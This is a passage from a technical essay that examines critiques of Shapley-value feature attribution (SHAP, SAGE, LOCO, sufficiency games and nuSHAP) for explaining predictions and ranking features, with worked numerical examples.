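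The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1 both before and after the addition. In the additive game, the best order is 1, 2, 3, with an inclusion AUC of 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. In the summed game, this order has an AUC of 3 + 7 + 6 = 16, but the order 2, 1, 3 has an AUC of 4 + 7 + 6 = 17.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this in their Theorem 4.1. For three or more players, we can divide all the possible rankings into at least two groups such that, for any game and any of these groups, adding some null game puts every best ranking in that group. With three players, each group consists of the two rankings that have the same player in the middle, so the Shapley values can never determine which player belongs there. The theorem doesn't hold for two players, because adding w raises the inclusion AUC of both orders equally.

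They also found a four-player example by random search. For each of two games, ranking the players by Shapley value gives the best possible inclusion AUC. For the sum of the two games, ranking by Shapley value gives −30, the worst of all 24 orders, while the best order gives 0. Explaining a forest by adding up the scores of its trees relies on the same kind of addition, although the games here are arbitrary numbers and don't come from trained trees.

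Their theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that dropping linearity would remove the problem. No rule that returns n numbers and varies smoothly with the game can give a different answer for every game, so a smooth nonlinear rule must also give some different games the same scores. For one family of three-player games, a nonlinear rule that Li and colleagues propose returns the scores 2, 1 and 1 even as the value of two of the pairs goes from 3 to 5. Player 1's Shapley value rises from 1.33 to 2 over the same change.

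If a linear rule gives every feature zero in some game, adding that game to any other game can't change the attributions. A nonlinear rule could ignore the added game when it doesn't affect the user's question and reflect it when it does. For a narrow enough question, n numbers are enough. For example, a rule could find the feature ranking with the highest inclusion AUC and number the features in that order, and it would make no mistakes on that measure. The objection to linearity is strongest when the user has a question like this in mind, and the Shapley axioms don't include one.

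Li and colleagues also claim that Bilodeau and colleagues' result relies on the null space that linearity creates. This is true only in a trivial sense, because the models in that result differ by at most a constant game, and nearly every attribution rule ignores constants, including the nonlinear rules that Li and colleagues propose.

### Rankings of nearly equivalent models

A more recent theorem sounds similar but does not concern the Shapley axioms. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, which here means correlated with one another. A ranking is faithful if it agrees with the importance scores of the model it describes, stable if it stays the same after retraining, and complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. In a footnote, they distinguish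 this sense of "complete" from SHAP's completeness axiom.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose a lender trains the same kind of model twice, with different random seeds. One model relies more on income and the other more on the ratio of debt to income, which carries much of the same information. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and the debt ratio first for the other, but a stable ranking has to give the same order for both. Only a tie would avoid this contradiction, and completeness doesn't allow ties.

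The argument does not depend on how the importance scores are calculated. They could be average absolute SHAP scores over a dataset or come from a method that violates all four Shapley axioms. The theorem requires only that some models rank the two features in opposite orders, which statisticians call the Rashomon property.

Caraker and colleagues also estimate how often rankings change. If two features are interchangeable and each is equally likely to rank higher, two training runs will disagree about their order half the time. They measured a disagreement rate of 48 percent for such a pair in a breast cancer dataset, and report some instability in 68 percent of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1 percent, but the resulting rankings include ties. Their formula for the size of the effect is less accurate. For boosted trees with a correlation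 of 0.9, it predicts that the favored feature will be used 5.26 times as often as the others, but the measured ratios ranged from 1.30 to 2.49, depending on tree depth.

The paper is a preprint by three independent researchers. They checked the theorem with Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof. This makes the four-line argument very secure, but it doesn't test the experiments or show that the assumptions fit real models. The paper also wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, an error reviewers might have caught, since the Shapley value satisfies both.

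The instability also isn't necessarily a fault in the explanations. If the lender used one of its two models to refuse an applicant, the explanation should describe that model, even if the other model's explanation would differ. The result matters more for people who treat one model's ranking as a finding about the world, such as which factors cause loan defaults.

### Does every short explanation fail?

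Defenders of SHAP can reply that any explanation short enough to read must leave out most of what a complex model does. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give this reply some mathematical support in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, though they draw a more pessimistic conclusion from it.

Günther and colleagues imagine someone who knows what class of functions the model belongs to and has seen its prediction for one instance. An explanation will usually rule out some of the functions that fit that prediction, but they call it informative only if the remaining functions are also less complex as a class. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise. SHAP is not informative about decision trees in general, and neither are anchors, which are simple rules that nearly guarantee a prediction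 and so resemble the sufficient sets that Marques-Silva and his colleagues prefer. Gradients and counterfactual explanations are not informative about differentiable functions. The Shapley axioms can't be the reason counterfactual explanations are uninformative, because a counterfactual explanation is just an altered input with a different prediction.

This definition is demanding. An applicant who learns that two more years at her address would have got her the loan knows something useful, even if the functions that fit this fact are as complex as before. This explanation is also much shorter than a list of SHAP scores. The reply about short summaries therefore removes some of the blame from the axioms, but it doesn't justify a summary that omits the answer to the user's question.

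Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP becomes informative for shallow decision trees, and counterfactual explanations for Lipschitz-continuous functions. They suggest that developers could disclose such properties along with an explanation, or guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the instance. If our applicant had a guarantee that the score stays at 0.20 for anyone between 4.5 and 5.5 years, she could rule out models A and B, and she would know that half a year more or less does not change her score.

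## The case against using the axioms to select or rank features overall

People also use Shapley values to decide which features matter most across a population. A bank with 200 columns of customer data may want to rank them, or keep the best 20 and stop paying for the rest. Several statisticians think the Shapley axioms are poorly suited to these tasks, even where they work for explaining single predictions.

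### Two ways to get one score per feature

The simplest way to rank features overall is to compute SHAP scores for many cases and average their absolute values. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from canceling out. But these averages no longer satisfy all the axioms, because they don't add up to anything in particular and aren't linear. For example, the models f and −f get the same positive scores, but their sum, which is 0 for everyone, gets scores of 0. The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't support the ranking, even though the individual scores satisfy the axioms.

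The other way is to apply the Shapley value to a different game. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set of features as the amount by which it reduces the model's average error:

v(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)].

Here Y is the true outcome, ℓ measures the error (for example, the squared difference), f_S is the model's average output given the features in S, and f_∅ is its average output overall. SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game.

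The two methods can disagree completely. Suppose the outcome equals x₁, but a badly trained model outputs x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and standard normal. Each feature's SHAP score is its own value, so both have a mean absolute score of 0.80. The performance game looks like this.

| Features known | Model's average output | Mean squared error | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
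| x₁ | x₁ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | x₂ | 2 | −1 |
| both | x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 0 |

The SAGE values are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. Mean absolute SHAP scores correctly describe how much each feature moves the output, and the negative SAGE value shows that x₂'s effect is harmful. Covert and colleagues used SAGE values this way to find corrupted data. When they shifted the month by one in a bank's test data, the month's SAGE value dropped.

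The axioms make more sense in this game than in the game for one prediction. Efficiency makes the values add up to a meaningful total, the model's whole improvement over always predicting the average. Linearity is also useful, because the population's game is the average of the games for individual cases, so a feature's SAGE value is the average of its Shapley values for the error on each case. Kumar and colleagues' objection that a loan applicant has no second game to add does not apply here.

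SAGE values also did fairly well in tests. For each of five datasets, Covert and colleagues drew several thousand subsets of features, retrained a model on each subset, and measured how well the subset's total score correlated with the model's performance. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the correlation was 0.4868 for SAGE, 0.4865 for scoring each pixel by how well it alone predicts the digit, and −0.45 for removing one pixel at a time and retraining. Models retrained on only the highest-ranked pixels were most accurate when the ranking came from SAGE. Scoring each pixel alone was best at finding pixels that don't matter.

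This is evidence that a Shapley ranking can be useful for choosing features, but the comparison was only with other scoring rules, not with a method that searches directly for a good set of features.

### Sharing a taxi and choosing a feature

Some researchers have gone further and proposed the Shapley value as a selection method. *Interpretable feature subset selection* (2020), for example, justifies it with Young's axioms and describes efficiency as guaranteeing an equitable distribution of the total among the features. Sarpong and Commey regard going from a score to a selection rule as a separate modelling decision that the axioms don't settle.

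In *Shapley values for feature selection*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) argue that the axioms can work against selection. One of their toy games is about sharing a taxi. Suppose three passengers ride along the same road, the fares to their stops are 3, 7 and 10, and any group pays the fare to its farthest stop. All three passengers split the cost of the first stretch (3) equally, the second and third split the cost of the next stretch (4), and the third pays for the final stretch (3) alone. The Shapley values are therefore 1, 3 and 6.

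This is a sensible way to divide a fare. Suppose instead that the players are features and the fares are predictive performance, so that the third feature contains all the information in the other two. Someone choosing features should keep only the third, because dropping the others loses no performance. The Shapley values give the other two a combined 40 percent of the credit. An analyst who keeps the top features until their scores cover 80 percent of the total would keep the third and one that adds nothing to it.

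The taxi game at least ranks the best feature first, but with duplicated features the ranking itself is wrong. Suppose we predict house prices from a house's age, its floor area in square metres and its floor area in square feet. Age alone explains 25 percent of the variation in price and floor area alone explains 60 percent. The two are independent, so together they explain 85 percent.

Age always adds 25 percentage points to the explained variation, so its Shapley value is 25. The two area columns split 60 points equally and get 30 each. An analyst who keeps the two highest-scoring features will keep both area columns, which together explain 60 percent of the variation. Age and either area column would explain 85 percent. Removing the weakest feature and recomputing the scores does not help, because age has the lowest score and is removed first.

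The cause is symmetry. The two area columns are interchangeable, so any symmetric rule has to give them the same score. If that score is higher than age's, the two area columns rank first and second, although the best pair is one area column and age. If it is lower, age ranks first, although the best single feature is an area column. No symmetric rule can produce the correct order, which is one area column, then age, then the other area column.

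Efficiency causes a different problem. If the dataset had five area columns, they would have to share the same 60 points, and each would get 12. Age would rank first, and an analyst who dropped every feature below 15 points would lose all the floor area information. Fryer and colleagues also name efficiency and symmetry as axioms that work against feature selection. After their toy games, they ran four simulations with several versions of the Shapley value, including SHAP and SAGE. Because the simulations, like the toy games, were designed around a suspected problem, they can't show how common it is in real data.

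Methods that choose a set of features directly can keep one of two interchangeable features and drop the other. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), by the three researchers who proposed SAGE, lists properties that these methods share. They satisfy a form of symmetry in which, if an optimal set contains only one of two interchangeable features, swapping it for the other gives another optimal set. They also satisfy a version of the dummy axiom, but apparently nothing like efficiency or additivity. These properties don't single out one method, so switching to these methods means giving up the uniqueness argument.

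### The statistical critique

Verdinelli and Wasserman compare the Shapley value with a simpler measure called LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which is how much the prediction error rises when we drop a feature and refit the model. They note that with squared error, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO values, one for each submodel the feature could join.

LOCO is easy to interpret and needs only one extra model per feature. Verdinelli and Wasserman cite a result that accurate Shapley estimates need a number of submodels proportional to the sample size, which can mean thousands of refits. They conclude that the Shapley value takes far more computation than LOCO and offers little beyond it.

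Their main complaint, which applies to both measures, is that a feature's score changes when the feature correlates with others, even if its role in the outcome stays the same. They call this correlation distortion and illustrate it with a linear model in four cases. The table shows the results for the first of ten features, each with a variance of 1. A feature that matters has a coefficient of 1.

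| Case | Squared coefficient of x₁ | LOCO | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only x₁ matters, all features independent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only x₁ matters, all features identical | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| The other nine matter, all features independent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The other nine matter, all features identical | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

In the second case, both measures make x₁ look unimportant, although the outcome depends on nothing else. In the fourth, x₁ does nothing and has a large Shapley value. (Verdinelli and Wasserman's formula for that case omits the division among the features and would give 100. The ten features explain a variance of 9² = 81 between them, so each gets 8.1.)

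These cases are less decisive than they look. If all ten features are identical, the data can't show which of them the outcome depends on. "Nine times x₁" and "the sum of the other nine" are the same number for every person in the population, so a positive score for x₁ is defensible. Verdinelli and Wasserman partly agree, saying that an importance measure free of correlation couldn't be estimated in the second case, and that which answer is correct is a matter of opinion. They would rather report the importance of x₁ as unknown than as a small number.

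They also propose axioms of their own to replace Shapley's:

- Functional dependence: a feature's importance is zero if and only if the expected outcome, given all the features, doesn't depend on it.
- Correlation-free: importance may depend on how the feature is distributed and on how the others are distributed, but not on how they are related to each other.
- Linear agreement: in a linear model, a feature's importance is its squared coefficient.

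None of Shapley's four axioms is on this list. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that the third item on the list is the most debatable, and they say that dropping it wouldn't change their main points.

The Shapley value violates the first two axioms. Suppose that the outcome is x₁, and that x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.6, as before. On its own, x₂ explains 0.6² = 36 percent of the variation in the outcome, but it adds nothing once we know x₁. Its Shapley value is the average of 0.36 and 0, which is 0.18, and x₁ gets the remaining 0.82. LOCO gives x₂ the zero that the first axiom requires, but it gives x₁ only 0.64, because x₂ can partly replace it.

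One remedy is to divide a feature's LOCO value by the variance that remains in the feature once we know all the others. For x₁ this gives 0.64/0.64 = 1, its squared coefficient. The normalized version meets all three axioms in linear models, unless some features determine others exactly, but it doesn't meet the second axiom in general. Another version, decorrelated LOCO, meets the second axiom in general. It is the value LOCO would have if the feature kept its own distribution but were independent of all the others.

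Decorrelated LOCO has a serious practical weakness because it depends on the expected outcome for combinations of features that almost never occur, such as a ten-room house with 30 square metres of floor area. A fitted model has to extrapolate to these cases. Interventional SHAP has the same problem with impossible inputs. In one of Verdinelli and Wasserman's simulations, the second feature was about three times the square of the first, so most combinations were missing and the estimate of decorrelated LOCO was badly biased. They call removing the effect of correlation a "Faustian bargain" and recommend normalized LOCO, although it does not satisfy their own axioms.

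In most of Verdinelli and Wasserman's four simulated settings, normalized LOCO did better than the Shapley value as correlation increased. However, they judged both measures by closeness to a correlation-free value, so readers who don't accept the second axiom have little reason to accept the comparison. Standard random forests also underestimated LOCO more and more as correlation rose, so they had to fit a linear regression first and then a forest to the residuals.

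### A minimal requirement

Reyero Lobo and colleagues doubt that every importance measure should remove the effect of correlation. They also use the example of house prices, where floor area and the number of rooms overlap. Someone who wants to know what each contributes uniquely should rate both lower because of the overlap, but someone who only wants to know whether each is a useful predictor shouldn't. So whether the effect of correlation is a distortion depends on what the person wants to know.

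They therefore require much less than Shapley or Verdinelli and Wasserman do. Their only requirement, the minimal axiom, is that a feature's importance is zero if and only if the feature is independent of the outcome given all the other features. In symbols, ψ(j) = 0 if and only if Xⱼ ⊥ Y | X₋ⱼ, where ψ(j) is the importance of feature j and X₋ⱼ is all the other features. Under standard assumptions about noise, this is equivalent to Verdinelli and Wasserman's first axiom.

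Stating it this way helps because statisticians already have tests for conditional independence, some of which limit the rate of false discoveries. Keeping the 20 features with the highest scores does not limit that rate. Reyero Lobo and colleagues want researchers to first define the quantity they care about and check that it meets the axiom, then choose a way to estimate it, and then attach a statistical guarantee to the features they report.

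Conditional SAGE fails the axiom, since it gives x₂ a score of 0.18. Reyero Lobo and colleagues say that a feature gets a score of zero only if it is independent of the outcome and all the other features. This condition is slightly too strong, because a feature that correlates only with other irrelevant features also gets zero. Their point still holds for most real datasets, where an irrelevant feature usually correlates with a relevant one.

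Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested twelve measures on simulated data with ten correlated features, five of which affected the outcome. Only three measures gave a score above zero to the irrelevant feature they show: conditional SAGE, a version of it that uses each feature alone, and a method that trains a model on each feature alone. In a dataset on bicycle rentals, the same three gave importance to the year, and the others gave it none. The true answer for the rentals is unknown, so they repeated the test with an artificial feature that correlated with the other features but had no effect, and reached the same conclusion.

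Marginal SAGE, which uses interventional averaging, satisfies the axiom, assuming the model has learned the true relationship. Covert and colleagues' algorithm computes this version in practice because conditional sampling takes a lot of computation. So the objection about irrelevant features applies to one version of the game, and an analyst can avoid it without giving up any Shapley axiom. However, an overfitted model may rely on an irrelevant feature, and marginal SAGE will then give that feature a nonzero score.

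Meeting the minimal axiom isn't enough for good selection either. The axiom determines which features score zero but doesn't restrict the size of the other scores. It also needs the assumption that no feature is an exact function of the others, since two exact copies would both get zero. Near copies can get tiny scores even from LOCO, which meets the axiom. If the two area columns came from two slightly inaccurate surveys, each would add almost nothing to the other, and an analyst who dropped every feature with a small LOCO value would lose both columns and most of the model's accuracy.

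### Taking the largest contribution

In 2021, Amnon Catav and colleagues proposed different axioms for a measure they call marginal contribution feature importance. They wanted to explain the data rather than a particular model, and they were concerned that Shapley values shrink when several features carry the same information. They assume that adding a feature to a set never lowers the set's value, and they have three axioms. A feature's importance must be at least as large as what it adds to all the other features together. It must never rise when other features are removed from the dataset. It must also be the smallest number that satisfies these two conditions.

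These axioms also lead to a single rule, that a feature's importance is the largest marginal contribution it makes to any set of other features. If we keep only the feature and a set S of other features, then by the first axiom the feature's importance in this smaller dataset is at least its marginal contribution to S. By the second, its importance in the full dataset is at least as large as in the smaller one. Since this is true for every S, the importance is at least the largest marginal contribution, and by the third axiom it is exactly that.

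In the house-price example, age scores 25 and each of the two area columns scores 60. These scores would be the same with five area columns. Under this rule, adding an exact copy of a feature never changes another feature's score, because a set has the same value whether it contains the copy or the original. Shapley values can change, as in the earlier single-prediction example, where duplicating a column lowered an unrelated feature's value from 3 to 2.67.

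The rule gives up efficiency, since the three scores add up to 145 in a model that explains 85 percent. It keeps symmetry, so the two area columns still tie, and the top two features are still the wrong pair. It also gives more credit than the Shapley value to features that only correlate with a cause. In the example with a correlation of 0.6, x₂ gets 0.36 instead of 0.18.

Verdinelli and Wasserman's question about poor submodels matters more here, because one submodel determines the whole score, and for redundant features it is often the one that contains no others. The score also tends to be too high, because it is the largest of many noisy estimates, each made from a limited sample.

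### Disentangling correlated features

Wasserman has since co-written *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2026; first version 2025), which proposes a measure designed to share credit among correlated features. The method first converts the features into new variables that are independent of one another, using optimal transport, a technique for turning one distribution into another while moving the data as little as possible. It then measures the importance of each new variable, which is easier because correlation no longer interferes. Finally, it divides that importance among the original features according to how strongly each of them responds to each new variable.

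In the linear example with a correlation of 0.6, the conversion gives two new variables, one closely tied to x₁ and the other to x₂. The first explains 0.90 of the variation in the outcome and the second explains 0.10. Each original feature gets 90 percent of the credit for the variable closely tied to it and 10 percent of the credit for the other.

| | From the first new variable (0.90) | From the second new variable (0.10) | Total |
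|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| x₂ | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

These scores equal the Shapley values. The two methods always agree for a linear model with two standardized features, and both split the credit equally between exact copies. They can differ when there are more features or when the relationship is not linear. In the two-feature linear case, the difference is therefore in the computation. Du and colleagues don't have to fit a model for every subset of features or estimate how each feature depends on the others, and they derive confidence intervals for the scores. However, the scores depend on the conversion, which the user has to choose.

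Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that this method meets their minimal axiom only for the new variables. It can give credit to irrelevant original features, and they point out that this leads to many false discoveries. Du and colleagues themselves warn that the scores show how correlated features carry predictive information and are not meant for feature selection.

### When sharing credit is useful

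Du and colleagues' distinction is the best reply to the critics in this section. They accept that measures like LOCO suit feature selection, data acquisition and compression, where a second copy of the same information is useless. But a biologist studying correlated genes may want to know every gene that carries the signal, and an auditor looking for stand-ins for race wants a similarly complete list. If a model uses postcode and three other columns that all reveal race, LOCO could score all four near zero, and the auditor would miss them.

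The reply justifies giving credit to correlated features, but it doesn't justify making them share a fixed total. This table compares the rules on the house prices.

| Rule | Age | Area (m²) | Area (sq ft) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 25 | 30 | 30 | 85 |
| LOCO | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Largest marginal contribution | 25 | 60 | 60 | 145 |

If the area columns were instead stand-ins for race, an auditor would want to know that either of them can contribute 60 points by itself, but the Shapley values give each only 30. A company could shrink these values further by adding more such columns. Each column's largest marginal contribution would be more useful to the auditor. So would merging the area columns into one player, if the auditor knew which ones to merge.

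Splitting a fixed total equally is most useful when there is a total to divide, such as a payment to the companies that supply the data. Someone who wants the smallest adequate set of features isn't dividing anything. For the house prices, they only need to choose floor area first and then find which remaining column adds the most to it.

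## Keeping the axioms and changing the game

Using the same formula to explain a different quantity removes some of the failures described so far. In the university example, gender scored 0 when the game used the applicant's numerical score and −0.25 when it used the admission decision. Several researchers conclude that the axioms are sound and that the mistake is in the value function.

### One set of axioms, many answers

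In *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi compared the ways researchers had turned predictions into games and found that these can give very different attributions. In their view, this makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a reason for choosing a method.

The Shapley values for a single prediction can differ a lot depending on the game. The table gives them for the model f = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ from the first section at x₁ = x₂ = 1, where the output is 6.

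| Value of a set of features | x₁ | x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average output, features independent | 2.25 | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| Conditional average output, features always equal | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Output with the other features set to 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Output with the other features set to x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms. The last two rows replace the population with a single reference input, called a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi favored this approach, which they named Baseline Shapley, and backed it with its own uniqueness result. It never gives credit to a feature that the model ignores. But someone has to choose the baseline, and the last two rows differ only in that choice.

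Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva also reject baselines in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024). Their counterexample is a model that outputs 1 when x₁ = 1 and 2x₂ otherwise. At (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the empty set is worth 0, {x₁} is worth 1, {x₂} is worth 2 and both together are worth 1. So x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1, although x₁ = 1 guarantees the output. They also object that a baseline game uses the model's outputs only on mixtures of the input and the baseline. If a feature has a third possible value, the model's behavior there can change which features are relevant without changing any score.

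### A game about guarantees

Létoffé and colleagues trace all the failures they had found to the value function. They fix this by giving a set of features the value 1 if it is sufficient (it guarantees the prediction) and 0 otherwise. They keep Shapley's formula, so the new scores satisfy the four axioms in the new game.

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik used games of this kind in 1954 to measure voting power, and Serrano's parliament is an example. The fixed features correspond to the parties that vote for a law, and a guaranteed prediction corresponds to a majority. If we fix the features one at a time in a random order until the prediction is certain, a feature's score is the probability that it is the last one fixed. This is easier to interpret than an ordinary Shapley value, whose meaning Verdinelli and Wasserman found unclear. Scores can't be negative, because fixing more features never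 undoes a guarantee. They add up to 1 unless the prediction was certain from the start.

The table compares the two kinds of score on three examples from the section on logic.

| Example | Feature | SHAP score | Score in the sufficiency game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honors student | Honors status | 0 | 1 |
| | Urban household | 0.08 | 0 |
| | Sciences | −0.50 | 0 |
| Silent alarm | Alarm is on | 0.17 | 0 |
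| | Each closed window | −0.12 | 0.33 |
| Switch, all three features at 1 | x₁ | 0 | 0.17 |
| | x₂ | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| | x₃ | 0.13 | 0.17 |

In the switch, the minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₂, x₃}. Fixing x₂ completes one of them in four of the six orders, while fixing x₁ and fixing x₃ each do so in one.

We could also start from changes instead of guarantees, and make a set worth 1 if changing only its features could change the prediction. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the scores would be the same. Suppose that x₂ completes the guarantee in some order. If we then release the features in the reverse order, releasing x₂ is what first makes a different prediction possible. Every order is as likely as its reverse, so the two probabilities are equal. (They present the underlying theorem as new, but game theorists already knew that a game and its mirror image, or dual, have the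 same Shapley value.)

### Three requirements for the value function

Létoffé and colleagues chose this game because it meets three requirements.

Changing the numbers that label a model's classes must not change the scores, as long as no other class gets the same number as the predicted class. SHAP scores fail this requirement. When the student tree's predictions for non-honors arts students changed from 4 and 7 to 2 and 3, the score for honors status rose from 0 to 0.28. The sufficiency game uses only whether an output matches the prediction, which this relabeling doesn't change, so the same sets remain sufficient and honors status still scores 1.

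A feature must score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, meaning that it belongs to no minimal sufficient set. The sufficiency game ensures this. If S is not sufficient but becomes sufficient when we add feature i, we can remove features from the larger set until it is a minimal sufficient set. That set must include i, because otherwise S would already have been sufficient. So only relevant features can contribute. Conversely, a relevant feature contributes 1 when it joins the rest of a minimal sufficient set that contains it, and since no contribution is negative, its score is positive. The dummy axiom therefore covers every irrelevant feature in this game, which it did not do when a set's value was an average output.

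Finally, the method must work when the classes aren't numbers. To average "approve", "refer" and "refuse", someone must first assign them numbers, but checking whether two decisions are the same doesn't require this.

The requirements about numbers are less pressing than they look, because people often apply SHAP to the probability a model assigns to a class, and that probability already has a meaning. If a lender's model outputs a default risk of 0.30, the difference between 0.31 and 0.90 matters, and an explanation that treats both as "not 0.30" loses that difference.

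Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change to the game, in which a set's value is the share of matching inputs that get the same prediction. This meets the requirements about numbers, and existing SHAP software can estimate the scores if we replace the model with one that outputs 1 for "same prediction" and 0 otherwise. On six small decision trees from their earlier work on SHAP's failures, the ordinary SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 instances, and the modified version never did. But the milder game can still make this mistake. The alarm's output is already yes or no, so the milder game only reverses the signs of the SHAP scores, and the irrelevant on-off switch still has the largest score in absolute value.

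### Estimating the scores with nuSHAP

Like SHAP scores, the sufficiency scores take too long to compute exactly when there are many features. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) presents nuSHAP, a program that estimates the sufficiency scores with the sampling method from the first section, which averages each feature's marginal contributions over random orders. Javier Castro, Daniel Gómez and Juan Tejada published this method in 2009.

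In the sufficiency game, each order gives a credit of 1 to one feature and 0 to all the others. A feature's estimate is the share of drawn orders in which it completes the guarantee. An irrelevant feature never does, so its estimate is exactly 0 however few orders we draw. A relevant feature that rarely completes the guarantee can also get an estimate of 0 by chance.

The user chooses how large an error to accept and how often the estimate may miss by more. Marques-Silva and his colleagues wanted each estimated score to have a 98.5 percent chance of being within 0.0015 of the true value. This takes about 660,000 orders for a feature whose score is near one half, by the usual normal approximation.

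For each order, we have to check whether sets of features are sufficient. For some models, we can run these checks on the model itself. In a decision tree, for example, we can follow every branch compatible with the fixed features, and the set is sufficient if all the leaves we reach give the same prediction. For large neural networks and similar models, logical checks take far too long to repeat this many times.

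In those cases, nuSHAP checks a sample of inputs and the model's outputs for them. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features gets the same prediction as the instance. The time for one check grows only with the number of features times the number of inputs, and the check doesn't require access to the model's internals. On ten tabular datasets, nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds on average, and its rankings often disagreed with SHAP's.

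Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". In the four-input model from the section on logic, x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 and x₂ is irrelevant. Suppose the sample contains every input except (0, 1). The only sampled input with x₂ = 1 is then the instance itself, so {x₂} passes the check and x₂ scores 1/2. Their claim that nuSHAP is guaranteed not to mislead is therefore true only of the sample.

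When there are many features, a sample usually misses many of the possible inputs. Twelve yes-or-no features have 4,096 combinations, so if the inputs are spread evenly, a sample of 4,000 will contain about one that matches the instance on all twelve. Those twelve features then look sufficient because the sample has almost no inputs that could contradict them. One of the datasets that Marques-Silva and his colleagues used has 166 features, and the sample for it averaged about 3,900 inputs. Numerical features have a similar problem. If an applicant earns $41,237 and nobody else in the sample does, her income alone "guarantees" the prediction. The user can treat similar incomes as equal, but the scores then depend on how similar they have to be.

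### Other ways to count the same sets

The Shapley value is only one way to turn sufficient sets into scores. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Gagan Biradar and colleagues, 2024) proposes three others that use only the minimal sufficient sets. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares these three with the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and several other rules from the study of voting power.

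The Holler-Packel score of a feature is the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it. The Deegan-Packel score is a weighted version that divides one point equally among the members of each minimal set and averages the feature's points over all the minimal sets. Jinqiang Yu, Alexey Ignatiev and Peter Stuckey had already proposed these two scores for explaining models under the name formal feature attribution. The Responsibility score is 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal set that contains the feature.

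For example, suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady income and either a guarantor or both collateral and a clean record. An applicant with all four has two minimal sufficient sets, {income, guarantor} and {income, collateral, clean record}.

| Rule | Income | Guarantor | Collateral | Clean record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.25 |
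| Deegan-Packel | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Responsibility | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

Holler-Packel gives the guarantor and collateral the same score, although the guarantor needs only one other feature to secure the loan and collateral needs two. Responsibility gives income and the guarantor the same score, although nobody gets a loan without an income. Létoffé and colleagues give more extreme cases. If one feature guarantees a prediction by itself, and the only other minimal sets that guarantee it are two sets of five features with four in common, Holler-Packel gives each of the four shared features 2/3 and the feature that is sufficient by itself 1/3.

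The three rules of Biradar and colleagues can also rank the features differently if we count minimal sets of changes instead of minimal sufficient sets. The lender would refuse this applicant if she lost her income, or if she lost her guarantor and either of the other two. Of these three sets, income is in one and the guarantor is in two, so Holler-Packel now ranks the guarantor first. The Shapley and Banzhaf scores are the same either way. Létoffé and colleagues regard these two scores as the most interesting of those they compare. One practical advantage of the rules based on minimal sets is that they don't require checking the larger sufficient sets.

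### A test that the game was built to pass

The relevance requirement does not determine how to rank the relevant features. All five rules in the table give 0 to exactly the irrelevant features, but they rank the relevant ones differently. Létoffé and colleagues defend their preferences among the rules partly by intuition, calling it "apparent" which feature should come first, and partly by counting the axioms each rule satisfies. Among the scores they build on sufficient sets, only the Shapley version satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms. But that gives someone who doubts that those axioms suit explanations no new reason to accept them.

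Létoffé and colleagues had already used the second requirement as their standard when they called SHAP scores misleading, and the sufficiency game derives its values from the same sets that define relevance. The game provably never misleads in this sense, but the proof isn't evidence that its scores would help an applicant or an auditor. Showing that would take independent evidence, such as a test of whether people make better decisions with these scores than with SHAP.

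The axioms keep their form in the new game but lose much of what made them attractive for predictions. Efficiency used to make the scores add up to the prediction minus the average output, but now it makes them add up to 1 whatever the prediction is. Linearity used to let us explain a forest by averaging the explanations of its trees, which no longer works. Suppose one model outputs x₁ and another outputs x₁x₂, and both features equal 1. Their sufficiency scores are (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2), which average to (3/4, 1/4). But both features must be fixed to guarantee the output of the average of the two models, so its scores are (1/2, 1/2). The axiom still holds for sums of games, but the game of a combined model is no longer the sum of its members' games.

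### Size and direction

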